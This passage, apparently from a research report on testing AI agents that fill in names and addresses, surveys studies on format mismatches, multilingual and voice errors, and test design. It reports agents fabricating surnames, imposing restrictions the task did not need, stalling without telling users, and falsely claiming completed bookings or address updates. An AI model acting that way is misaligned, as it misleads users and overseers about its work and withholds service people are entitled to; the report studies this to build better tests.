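| The agent imposed a restriction that the task did not require | 18.9% |
| The agent lost track of what had changed or was already done | 6.4% |
| The agent made an execution error, such as a wrong parameter | 2.0% |
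| The evidence did not establish a cause | 21.3% |

Execution errors, the category closest to format mismatches, were rare. The agents were also good at correcting entries when told exactly what to fix. In 99 cases across five of the systems, a request came back with the name of the field to correct and the format required for its source. The agents resubmitted an acceptable request before the deadline in all 99 cases and achieved the goal in 91.

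Each of those corrections had a true answer in the simulated records. Sulastri's rejection would look much the same to an agent, since it also names a field and asks for a new entry. An agent that is very reliable at satisfying such requests may therefore be more likely to invent a surname, unless it first checks whether the user has one, though OptionWorld did not test this.

Agents can also respond to a rejection by doing too little. One running on Qwen asked for a rent review on day 19 and was told that its evidence did not match the required procedure. It guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to wait for it. On day 24 it was still waiting, which looks like patience in a log, although nobody had asked for such a record. Sulastri's agent could also decide that her surname will arrive later and leave the order unfinished without telling her.

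Such notes can be very persistent. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a false note forbidding it to contact someone it was allowed to contact. The model made a permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 trials with the false note, but in all 60 when they corrected the note. Anyone investigating why an agent has stopped should therefore read its saved notes as well as its latest messages.

### Whether format mismatches are fading

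Several findings suggest that format mismatches are becoming less common. Recent models rarely break the structure of a call, they follow simple rules such as capitalisation almost perfectly, and they correct an entry when an error message explains what is wrong. Some of the remaining errors may come from how developers present tools. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's built-in method for calling tools with one that describes the tools in ordinary instructions and accepts the call as ordinary text. With the second method, a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 96.0% on one set of simple tasks, but an even smaller one did slightly worse on another set. These scores cover all the steps of making a correct call, so they don't isolate format mismatches.

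These results are weaker evidence of a steady decline in errors than they seem. No study here tested old and new models on the same realistic rules for names and addresses. IFEval-FC comes closest to a comparison over time, and newer models usually did better on it, but its rules are artificial. In WildAGTEval, format rules reduced the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet by about the same amount, but reduced that of the model released between them far more. Details in other languages and scripts cause further errors that these mostly English tests miss.

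When a field can't hold Sulastri's true value, a better model can only be more willing to ask her or to tell her that the order can't go through. There is little evidence that newer models do this better. Some newer Claude models asked more often in Skripko's test, but GPT-5 asked less reliably than GPT-4o in WildToolBench. All of those models are at least a year old, and none of the tests had a required field with no true answer.

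A simple calculation shows why a shop could overlook this. Let *m* be the share of orders with a format mismatch and *e* the chance that the agent gets such an order wrong without anyone noticing. Let *u* be the share with an unrepresentable value and *f* the chance that the agent fabricates an entry. The share of orders with a silent failure is then roughly

*me* + *uf*

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 5%, *e* is 20%, *u* is 1% and *f* is 50%. Silent failures then affect 1.5% of orders, and a third of those failures involve unrepresentable values. If a better model reduces *e* to 2% but leaves *f* unchanged, the total falls to 0.6%, but people like Sulastri are no better off and now account for five-sixths of the failures.

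The studies described here do not provide enough data to put real numbers into this formula. Their tests give rough estimates of *e* for certain models and rules, and only indirect evidence about *f*. They give no estimate of *m* or *u*, which depend on a shop's customers and the fields in its checkout. Yu and colleagues drew on real users' conversations to design their tasks, but none of the studies measured how often a deployed agent put a false name or address in a customer's record, or how often this harmed a customer.

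## Checking details that arrive in another language, script or by voice

Nearly all of those tests gave the agent typed English. But Sulastri might write to her agent in Indonesian, have an address saved in Chinese characters, or phone the courier and speak to a voice agent. In each case, the agent has to convert her details before entering them in a field, and it can get them wrong even when it has understood her and chosen the right tool.

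### When the tool expects English

Liu and colleagues take their error rates for different languages from *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that two of them co-wrote. The study translated 200 English requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language. The tools stayed in English, and every value in a call had to match the expected text exactly.

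| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Every model tested made more errors in Chinese than in Igbo, although models learn from far less Igbo text. Luo and colleagues found that models often copied Chinese words straight into the fields but rarely copied Igbo words. A larger share of the Igbo errors were misunderstandings, which are harder to catch because the resulting value is in English and looks fine.

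Exact matching somewhat overstates the problem. If the translator turned "queen-size bed" into a phrase meaning "large bed", an agent that sent "large bed" failed. Still, when the researchers translated a request but left its key values in English, several models made fewer errors, and some did as well as on the English original. Copying was therefore a large part of the problem.

They also tried three fixes: telling the model to write every value in English, translating the request beforehand, and translating the values afterwards. All three reduced language errors in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought the error rate down to the English level. Translating the request beforehand generally worked best. In Igbo, the fixes helped little and sometimes made results worse.

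These fixes are risky for names and addresses. If Sulastri sends a parcel to her mother on Jalan Merdeka in Java, an agent that translates everything may address it to "Independence Street", which isn't on the street sign. An agent that spells out the Mandarin pronunciation of her own district's Chinese name, 北角, will write "Beijiao" instead of the official English name, North Point. To catch both mistakes, a tester can send the same order in each language customers use, then compare the values in the tool calls with a list written by someone who knows the places.

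A request can also lose information when no field contains a foreign word. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a user with two American contacts who tells an agent, "Delete my contact from the US". In English, the singular "contact" conflicts with the two matching records, and the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, passed all three attempts by asking which one the user meant. It passed two of three in Spanish and none in Chinese, Japanese or Indonesian, where a noun usually has the same form for one thing or several. If Sulastri asks in Indonesian to delete "alamat saya", she could mean one address or all of them. The agent should ask whenever a deletion matches more than one record, regardless of the grammar.

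### When the tool expects the user's language

An agent can also make the reverse error, writing English where the tool requires another language. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues studied this at Amazon in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026). In one of their examples, a Spanish speaker asks for "pan sin gluten" and the model orders "gluten-free bread", a phrase that a Spanish catalogue may not contain.

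A call can pass each of the five measures only if it has passed all the earlier ones. The table compares Spanish results for the original Qwen model, which has 14 billion parameters, and two trained versions. One version learned by imitating correct calls, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and receives a higher reward for better ones.

| What the measure asks | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement |
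|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model call a tool when it should? | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Did it choose the right tool? | 91.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| Did it supply every required field? | 91.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| Were the text values in the user's language? | 52.3% | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| Did the whole call match the correct one? | 32.3% | 40.4% | 51.5% |

The original model loses 39 percentage points at the language step, which a single overall score would not show. The test used only about 16% of cases, those where this error could arise or had already occurred, so these are not everyday failure rates.

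Chauhan and colleagues estimate that language mismatch accounts for 30% of the original model's failures and 47% of those that remain after reinforcement learning. Their formula appears to count the wrong calls. It subtracts the fifth measure from the fourth, which gives the calls that passed the language check and failed for some other reason. The calls that failed because of language are the difference between the third and fourth measures. As a share of the original model's failures, they come to

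(91.5 − 52.3) / (100 − 32.3) ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives 36% after reinforcement learning, so training made language a smaller part of the remaining problem, not a larger one.

When the researchers chose the best version of each model, the one trained by imitation got 67.4% of calls entirely right and the one trained by reinforcement learning got 55.3%. Reinforcement learning scores higher in the table only because the table compares the two methods after a similar amount of training. Imitation also lowered the model's score on English mathematics problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Instructing the original model to keep the user's language raised correct calls from 32.3% to 36.1%.

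A developer who trains a model this way should check names separately. On a second set of tests, reinforcement learning raised the share of ordinary text values in the right language from 48.5% to 81.2%, but place names and similar entries improved less, from 61.7% to 79.8%. The preferred answer for one flight was "París", with an accent, which an English-only booking tool might reject. The tool's description has to specify the language of each field, because neither English nor the customer's language is a safe choice for all of them.

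*BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 699 tasks in 23 languages, with most of the tools and databases translated along with the requests. All five completed fewer tasks in languages with little training text, such as Tamil and Lao. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51% of tasks in the best-resourced languages and 45% in those with little training text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46% and 36%.

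Another model sorted 1,600 failures by main cause and attributed only 3–5% of each agent's failures directly to language. That share was largest in Tamil, mostly because agents entered values in the wrong language. Luo and colleagues' results suggest a much bigger problem, but their tools accepted only English, whereas in BabelArena an agent could often get a value right by copying the customer's words.

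The 3–5% also leaves out many of the search problems that language caused. In BabelArena's shopping tasks, the search tool matched query words against a translated catalogue. Between 54% and 69% of product searches in the less-resourced languages found nothing, compared with 6–17% in English. On one task in Telugu, an agent began with English search phrases and searched 158 times to find four products, while the English version took five searches. An agent that looks up an existing customer in the wrong script might give up sooner and create a second record.

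A shop that combines tools from several countries may also have tool descriptions in several languages. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rate fell from 68% to 55% as the researchers translated some tools' descriptions into Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. Most of the drop came with the first added language.

Testers should vary the language of the request, the stored details and the required entry separately. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese across the instructions, the source text and the required answer. The language of the required answer affected results most. The tasks involved no tool calls, but the finding suggests varying the language each field requires first.

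### One name, several correct spellings

A name can often be transliterated (written in another script, usually by its sound) in several correct ways. The Chinese surname 張 is normally Zhang in mainland China, Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong. Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so محمد appears in passports as Muhammad, Mohammed or Mohamed.

Suppose Sulastri has a neighbour called 張美玲, whose passport reads Cheung Mei Ling. She has a flight booking and wants to add a suitcase:

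1. The airline's record has her surname as CHEUNG, copied from her passport.
2. She writes to her agent in Chinese and gives her name as 張美玲.
3. The tool accepts only Latin letters, so the agent writes "Zhang Meiling", which is correct in pinyin, the mainland's official system.
4. The tool compares ZHANG with CHEUNG and reports that no such booking exists.

This is a format mismatch, but the agent can't work out "Cheung" from the characters because the spelling depends on what an official once wrote on her documents. It has to copy the spelling from her passport or ask her. If it trusts the rejection and books a new seat for Zhang Meiling, the order will succeed, and she may find out at the airport that the ticket doesn't match her passport.

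Looser matching does not solve this. Turning ZHANG into CHEUNG takes three changes (Z to C, A to E, and an added U), so a search that allows two wrong letters still misses her. Looser matching would also return other people. "Cheng" is the usual Hong Kong spelling of 鄭 and the pinyin spelling of 程, which are different surnames.

Kuang and colleagues met a related problem when they translated 40 tasks into Chinese. Translating each field separately broke eight tasks because their parts no longer referred consistently to the same things. A shared list of translations reduced the number of broken tasks to three, and further checks by models and people reduced it to one. The finished benchmark keeps many names in their original form or gives each a single translation, so that tool calls still match. Chauhan and colleagues also left most names unchanged. Both choices make the tests fairer, but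 an agent could score well on them without having to choose between spellings such as Zhang and Cheung.

To test how an agent handles variant spellings, a tester can spell a customer's name one way in her request and another way in the system of record. The agent passes if it asks for the spelling on her documents, and fails if it creates a second record or tells her she has no booking.

### Names and numbers spoken aloud

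Voice agents have to work out spelling from sound. Some use a speech recogniser to write a transcript for a language model, while others process the audio directly. *EVA-Bench* (2026) measured how accurately recognisers transcribed names, confirmation codes, employee numbers and similar details. All but the best got between 59% and 78% right. Systems with better transcription also completed more tasks. If a task needs two such details and errors are independent, a recogniser that is right 78% of the time would get both right in 61% of calls.

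*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI that process audio directly, on 278 customer-service tasks. The agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clear American speech and no background noise, and 26–38% with noise, interruptions and varied accents. When the same tasks were given in writing, GPT-5, which could reason before answering, completed 85%, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, completed 54%. The three voice models date from December 2025 to February 2026.

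Every agent had instructions to ask customers to spell names, email addresses and reference numbers letter by letter, and to ask again if the identity check failed. The check was still the main obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after hearing them spelled, and then couldn't do anything else the customer wanted. In 26 of 91 failures that the researchers examined by hand, the first serious error was in transcription. Because all the agents asked for spelling, the results don't show how many errors it prevented.

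Spelling a detail aloud may not be enough, because the chance of an error grows with each letter. If an agent hears each letter correctly with probability *c*, it gets a name of *n* letters right with probability *c*ⁿ. At 98% per letter, it would record "Sulastri" correctly 85% of the time, but a 20-character email address only 67% of the time. Ordinary phone lines make letters harder to recognise because they cut off the high frequencies that distinguish "S" from "F". Saying "S for sugar" helps, since whole words are easier to tell apart.

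Reading the entry back lets the customer catch any remaining mistakes. If the agent mishears a share *h* of details and customers notice a share *r* of those mistakes, a share *h*(1 − *r*) goes into the record uncorrected. With *h* at 22% and *r* at 90%, that is about 2%. The main results of τ-Voice don't isolate the effect of reading back, so a shop would need to estimate *r* from its own calls. *r* will be low if the agent reads back whole names, because "Steven" and "Stephen" sound the same.

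The agent should also read from the stored record rather than from its memory of the conversation. In one τ-Voice call, an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. *BFCL Audio*, a set of about 6,200 spoken tool-calling tasks, likewise found that the worst mistakes were those that gave no sign anything had gone wrong, such as when an assistant hears "Austin" and confidently books a flight to Boston.

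Accents hurt some agents much more than others. In τ-Voice's shopping tasks, they reduced xAI's success rate from 48% to 30%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The voices were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to how real callers would fare.

### Callers the agent cannot understand

Some doctors' surgeries in England use voice agents to answer calls from patients who have little choice about phoning. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patients' organisation, describes an AI receptionist called Emma that takes messages for several surgeries. The most common complaint was that it struggled with Yorkshire accents. One patient couldn't make her answers understood in four separate calls, and at one surgery the system couldn't handle a patient's postcode. Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people mostly contact it when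 something has gone wrong, so these complaints don't give a failure rate.

In North Lincolnshire, patients of another practice with an AI receptionist called Emma reported mistakes with dates of birth, according to Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery*. Doctors there said the system had made the practice more efficient, with most patients contacted within hours.

In the best-known case, a 71-year-old woman recovering from a stroke tried five times to book an appointment and could not get past her surgery's AI receptionist. *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) recounts the case from a BBC report and an opinion article by the head of a business phone company. According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, the South Yorkshire surgery later withdrew the system, but she had already moved to another practice. Corbeels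 notes that the reports don't establish whether the system was generally faulty or how many other patients had the same trouble.

Asking a caller with impaired speech to repeat or spell her name may only produce more speech that the agent can't understand. She needs another way to give it, such as by text message, on the phone's keypad or through a person. Tests should include callers with impaired speech and check that the agent transfers them after one or two failed attempts, without requiring them to say a particular phrase. The surgery should also count calls that end before the agent has recorded a name, because these callers leave no patient record for staff to find.

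## Designing tests that find mismatches before deployment

A development team can find many of these mismatches before its customers do, but trying a few ordinary orders won't reveal them. The team has to start from the rules in the software, work out whom each rule excludes, and test the agent on those people:

1. List every required field, pattern, length limit and fixed list of choices in the schemas.
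2. Write down the belief about users that each rule implies.
3. Estimate whom the belief excludes and what a false entry would cost them.
4. Generate test cases for those people.
5. Decide in advance what counts as a pass.
6. Run the agent on a test copy of the system, then compare the stored record with the customer's true details.

### The assumption register

The first three steps produce an assumption register, a table with one row for each rule. The lists of false beliefs about names and addresses supply many of the entries. Part of the register for Sulastri's shop might look like this:

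| Rule | Belief about users | Who it excludes | Harm from a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| `last_name` is required | Every customer has a surname | People with one name | A driver may refuse to hand over the parcel |
| `postal_code` is required | Every address has a postal code | Customers in Hong Kong, among others | The parcel may go to the wrong depot |
| `last_name` holds up to 50 characters | No surname is longer | A few people with very long surnames | A shortened name may not match an identity card |
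| `birth_date` needs a day, month and year | Everyone knows their full date of birth | People whose documents give only a year | A later identity check may fail |
| `country` must be an official ISO code | Every address is in a listed country | Customers in Kosovo, which has no official code | The parcel may go to another country |

The schemas alone are not enough to fill in the first column, because a tool's code may not follow its description. *ToFu* (2026) generated tests from the descriptions of 3,405 tools and found 253 verified bugs in 118 of the programs that supply tools to agents. Many were security faults where the code did not enforce a limit the description implied. For each rule, a tester should therefore send one entry the description permits and one it forbids, and record what the software does with each.

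Some assumptions do not appear as explicit rules. A shop that recognises returning customers by phone number assumes that a number never passes to someone else, but its schema shows only a text field. The team can find such assumptions by asking how each later program uses the entry.

A company's own customer records are a poor guide to how many people a rule excludes, because they omit people the form rejected and don't distinguish those who got past it with a false entry. The shop could instead estimate this from the share of its deliveries that go to places without postal codes, or from population figures for the countries it serves. If the estimates differ, the register should give a range.

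A team can roughly estimate the total harm by multiplying the share of customers with a trait by the chance that the agent gets their order wrong. If 0.1% of customers have the trait and the agent gets 5% of their orders wrong, a shop with a million orders a year will send out about 50 wrong ones. The estimate helps the team decide what to repair first, but a low estimate is a bad reason to leave a row untested, because testing for a rare trait takes no more cases than testing for a common one.

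### Boundary values and awkward strings

Boundary tests use entries at a limit and just on either side of it. For a surname field with a limit of 50 characters, a tester would try surnames of 0, 1, 49, 50 and 51 characters. The 51-character surname should produce an error. If the system accepts it but drops the last letter, the tester has found a silent failure. Boundary tests also reveal where systems have different limits, such as when one payment company accepts an address line that another cuts off.

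Some limits count bytes, the units of computer storage, instead of characters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an accented letter such as "á" normally takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. A 50-byte field therefore holds 50 unaccented English letters but only 16 three-byte Chinese characters. Testers who try the limit only with English text will miss this. Boundary tests can't find problems that don't involve a limit, such as a valid postal code that a courier doesn't recognize.

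Many testers also keep a list of strings that have broken software before. For names and addresses, it might include the surnames Null, O and O'Sullivan, the postcode 00120, and Šedivý in both Unicode forms. The list takes minutes to run and catches old faults that return after an update. Testers should run each entry through changes, cancellations and refunds as well as the first order, because a customer like Morgan Null may have trouble only when trying to cancel.

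The list contains only known faults. Each string also needs a test customer. An agent that finds "null" in a profile with no other information may reasonably conclude that the surname is missing, so the test customer should say that Null is her surname.

### Property-based tests

In property-based testing, a tester states a rule, called a property, that should hold for every input, and a program generates many inputs to find one that breaks it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck, an influential library for this, in 2000, and Hypothesis is a similar library for Python. For the shop, one useful property is that the stored name equals the name the customer gave. Another is that every entry has a source in her messages, her profile or the tool's documentation.

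These tests are good at finding faults that affect many values. For example, a single random date has a 97% chance of exposing a form that reads the month first when the user enters the day first.

Language models can write the tests. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes one system that uses a model to propose properties from a function's documentation. Another, from *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), uses a coding agent that also reads the function's code and checks how other programs call it. Its developers reviewed 50 of its alarms, drawn from the 80% that a model ranked highest, and judged 28 to be real bugs.

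That coding agent tries to discard false alarms by asking, among other things, whether a caller could really supply the input that failed. The question is sensible, but here it could hide real failures, because a model that assumes everyone has a surname might dismiss a blank one as impossible. If the documentation is based on the same assumption, the model may write a test that requires the software to reject Sulastri. Someone who knows the register should read both the properties and the discarded alarms.

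The program that generates test customers can contain the same assumption. If it builds each customer by combining a first name with a surname, it will never create one with a single name, such as Sulastri, however many orders it generates.

### Paired tests

Paired tests, which researchers call metamorphic tests, run the same task twice with one detail changed. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either run, only how the two results should relate. If customers called Šedivý and Sedivy order the same item to the same address, the two orders should differ only in the name. Sometimes the result should change in a particular way. If a parcel to Jungholz ships from Germany instead of Austria, for instance, the agent should switch to the village's German postcode.

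*ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system after each run, such as whether a meeting is in the calendar. Comparing the wording of the runs would produce many false alarms, because two successful runs may take different steps and end with different messages.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes the largest trial of the method on language models. The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier work, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The results were mixed. One difficulty is that a failed pair doesn't show whether the fault lies in the instructions, the surrounding software or the model.

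A tester can narrow down where a name was changed by replacing the model's output with a prepared reply, one of the techniques in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026). If a prepared tool call contains "Šedivý" and the database still ends up with "Sedivy", some program between the two removed the accents. The evidence for this approach comes from case studies, which don't measure how much time it saves or how many more faults it finds. A test with a prepared reply also can't predict what the real model would have written.

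A pair passes if both orders are wrong in the same way. If the agent invents the same postal code for Sulastri and her neighbour, comparing their orders won't reveal the mistake.

### What ToolFuzz found

In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) combined random inputs with a form of paired testing to find faults in tools and their descriptions. They used 32 tools from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, and 35 they wrote themselves. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

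ToolFuzz finds crashes by feeding a tool random values until one causes an error. A language model then writes an ordinary request that would lead an agent to send that value. ToolFuzz gives the agent this request to check whether the fault could arise in normal use. The ToolFuzz paper compares this method with asking GPT-4o to invent troublesome requests directly, with or without the tool's source code.

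| Method | Requests tried | Requests that caused an error | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |
| GPT-4o, given the description | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
| GPT-4o, given the description and code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |

All three methods found about the same number of distinct errors, but ToolFuzz needed far fewer requests. The 11,326 failures in the second row were mostly repeats, so a team should judge a test by how many distinct errors it finds.

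Wrong answers are harder to detect because nothing crashes. ToolFuzz writes several versions of one request that mean the same thing, for instance with "San Francisco" in one and "SF" in another. It raises an alarm only if three checks all fail:

- the agent sends the tool the same values each time;
- the tool returns the same result each time;
- the agent's answers agree with an expected answer, which a language model produces by answering every version itself and taking the majority view.

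Milev and colleagues examined all 1,156 requests that ToolFuzz flagged and found 622 real errors and 534 false alarms (46%). A team would need time to review the false alarms. GPT-4o on its own found 11 real errors in one version and 15 in the other, with over 90% false alarms in both. ToolFuzz found at least 41 times as many real errors, although the paper's summary gives a factor of 20.

In one case, a driving-distance tool was asked five versions of a question about Paris and Lyon. It answered 939 kilometres to four of them and the correct distance, 465 kilometres, to only one, so agreement between versions is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The researchers fixed the problem by adding to the tool's description that every city must be given with its country.

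The alarms also helped improve other descriptions. When GPT-4o used them to rewrite the description of a tool that runs computer commands, an agent's success rate on file-management tasks rose from 21.5% to 30.4%. Rewriting the description without the alarms raised the success rate to 25.4% at best.

ToolFuzz would probably miss the problem with Sulastri's surname. An agent that always enters "Wijaya" sends the same value and gets the same result each time, so the first two checks pass and ToolFuzz reports no problem. ToolFuzz also takes its random values from Faker, a library that generates made-up personal details, with American names and addresses by default. A team can switch Faker to other countries but should still confirm that some of the generated customers have no surname or no postal code.

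### When a changed name changes more than its form

If a tester finds that Sulastri's order fails more often than one from Emily Walsh, the cause may be the missing surname, but the agent may also be treating the two women differently because of who it assumes they are.

Models can often infer a person's race from their name. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked models to guess the race of nearly 18,000 American voters from their names. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a usable answer for 91% of the voters and was right about 79% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for only half, but was right about 89% of those.

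*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's names affect the decisions models make about them. It gave four models invented job applicants, borrowers and patients and changed only the name, using names associated with white, Black and Hispanic men and women. Across 7,909 decisions, it found a consistent difference between the groups in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, all in hiring. In those four, names associated with white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

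This effect is small, and three of the four models came from one company. The models made each decision in a single reply without using any tools, so the result is weak evidence of how often a shopping agent would do the same. But it shows that changing a name can change an outcome even when no field rejects the input.

If changing a user's name changes how an agent behaves, a tester can't assume that the effect is about race, because names can also suggest social status and birthplace. When ten volunteers rated the names in AgentFairBench, 56% of their ratings of the Black-associated names indicated lower social status, compared with none for the white-associated names. In 95% of ratings of the Hispanic-associated names, they read the names as foreign-born. The names also differed in familiarity and ease of pronunciation.

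Testing the same Irish name with and without its accent, as in Siobhán and Siobhan, makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. If orders for Siobhán fail and orders for Siobhan succeed, the accent is the likely cause, but the accented spelling may also make the customer seem more likely to live in Ireland, or the model may have seen it less often.

Adding a second name helps separate the effect of the accent from the effect of the name's language. Suppose orders fail 12% of the time for Siobhán, 3% for Siobhan, 13% for José and 4% for Jose. The accent adds nine percentage points for both names, while changing from the Irish name to the Spanish one adds only one. To test the effect of having a single name the same way, the tester could compare Sulastri, who has no surname, with Sulastri Wijaya, another invented Indonesian customer who does have one.

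The two versions must also mean the same thing apart from the intended change. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) studied models that grade call-centre staff. They altered details such as a worker's name, past scores or politeness, and had another model check that each altered transcript kept its meaning. These changes reversed 5.4% to 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the model. For names and addresses, a person who knows the language should check the meaning, because a model may wrongly treat two spellings as equivalent.

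### Separating a real difference from chance

Agents can respond differently to the same request. In AgentFairBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score on only 35% of repeated identical requests, so a single failed pair proves little. The tester should run each version several times, including repeats with nothing changed, to see how much the results vary on their own.

Comparing more than two versions makes chance differences look larger. Suppose an agent fails 10% of orders at random, whatever the customer's name. The chance that two runs give different results is

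2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

With six spellings of a name, the chance that at least one result differs from the others is

1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ ≈ 47%

A tester who compared the 47% with the 18% would conclude that spelling matters when it has no effect. Morla and colleagues made this kind of mistake in an earlier draft, reporting a substantial disparity that was almost entirely an artefact. Comparing six spellings with six repeats of one spelling avoids the mistake.

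### How many cases are enough

If each case has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Suppose again that 0.1% of users have a trait and the agent fails 5% of them. If the tester picks users at random, *p* is 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005, and *n* is about 60,000. If every test customer has the trait, *p* is 0.05 and *n* is 59. It would still be 59 if only one user in a million had the trait, so even a small team can test for rare traits.

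| Failure rate in the cases tested | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.005% | about 60,000 |

An agent that passes every trial in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. After 300 successes in a row, a true failure rate of 1% is still barely plausible, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after *n* successes in a row is 3/*n*.

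That limit applies only to the kind of customer in the test. If 0.1% of users have a single name, a random sample of 300 customers has a 74% chance of including none of them. The trials also have to be independent. Running Sulastri's order 300 times shows how consistently the agent handles Sulastri, but not how it handles someone whose single name is in the surname field of their passport.

Small problems also add up across the register. If a system depends on 20 independent assumptions and each is false for 0.5% of users, the share of users with at least one false assumption is

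1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The assumptions are unlikely to be independent. Sulastri has neither a surname nor a postal code, and many other people who break one assumption probably break another. This overlap reduces the number of people affected but gives each of them more problems. The true share of people who break at least one assumption could be as low as 0.5%, if the same people break all of them, or as high as 10%, if nobody breaks more than one.

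Running 59 cases for each of the 20 assumptions takes 1,180 runs. The team should also include test customers who violate two assumptions at once, because an agent may handle each problem correctly alone but fail when they occur together. The 20 assumptions form 190 possible pairs, so testing each pair once would be manageable.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Testers should write down the acceptable results before running the agent. Otherwise, they could easily mistake a completed order with a plausible but wrong surname for a success. When the system accepts a true entry, the agent passes if the record contains that entry or an equivalent form the tester listed, such as "OSULLIVAN" on an airline booking. If the system accepts no true entry, the agent should also pass if it reports that the detail can't go in the field.

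It should not count as a pass for the shop, though, because Sulastri still can't buy anything. A single score would hide this, so the team needs separate results for the agent and the system:

| What happens to Sulastri's order | Agent | Shop's system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent explains that the shop requires a surname and places no order | Pass | Fail |
| The shop has a published rule for single names and the agent follows it | Pass | Pass |
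| The shop requires a surname and the agent enters "Wijaya" | Fail | Fail |
| The shop accepts a blank surname but the agent says it can't place the order | Fail | Pass |

The last row tests for an agent that gives up too easily. An agent that refused every unusual order would pass every test in which no true entry exists, so each of those tests needs a counterpart in which the unusual entry is correct. For example, a customer whose surname really is O should get her parcel.

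The expected result should also specify what the agent may ask. Sulastri's agent may ask for her surname once, and a simulated user or a person has to be ready to answer that she has none. If the agent then asks again or invents a surname, it fails the test.

### Checking the stored record

The agent's closing message is poor evidence that it has passed. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, altered an airline booking tool so that it reported success without changing the reservation. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent went on as though the booking had changed:

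| Had the agent seen the unchanged reservation? | Runs |
|---|---|
| No, never | 57 |
| Yes, but only after relying on the false report | 27 |
| Yes, before relying on the false report | 17 |

In 14 of the last 17 runs, the agent still said at the end that the change had gone through. An agent may therefore report its work falsely even if it checks it.

GPT-5.6 Luna checked the reservation again in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked again and relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs. A test based on closing messages would have passed all 30, even though the bookings never changed. He and colleagues created the fault deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often real tools report false successes.

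Testers should read the database directly and compare each field with a sheet of the customer's true details. A program can make most of these comparisons. It should normalise the stored name and the true name first, but it must not remove accents, because a missing accent is one of the errors the test should catch. Using a model to judge the agent's log instead is risky, because models diagnosed failures poorly from raw logs in tests by Bi and colleagues.

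The test should compare the whole database before and after the order, not just the fields the agent meant to change. This would reveal losses such as the passport number deleted from the father and son's airline booking, and any duplicate customer records the agent created.

The shop may store "Sulastri" correctly while the courier's label shows "Sulastri Sulastri" or "Sulastri N/A". The driver will compare Sulastri's identity card with the label, not the shop's database, so the test should continue until it has produced the label, the receipt and the courier's record.

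## Choosing between simulated users and real people for the tests

Another language model usually plays the customer in these tests. A simulated user costs little and can repeat an order 300 times. But its responses are based only on its instructions and training, so they may reflect the same assumption the team is trying to find.

### How τ-bench tests an agent

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Each task works as follows:

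1. A language model playing the customer receives an instruction with an identity, a request and some preferences. The agent never sees it.
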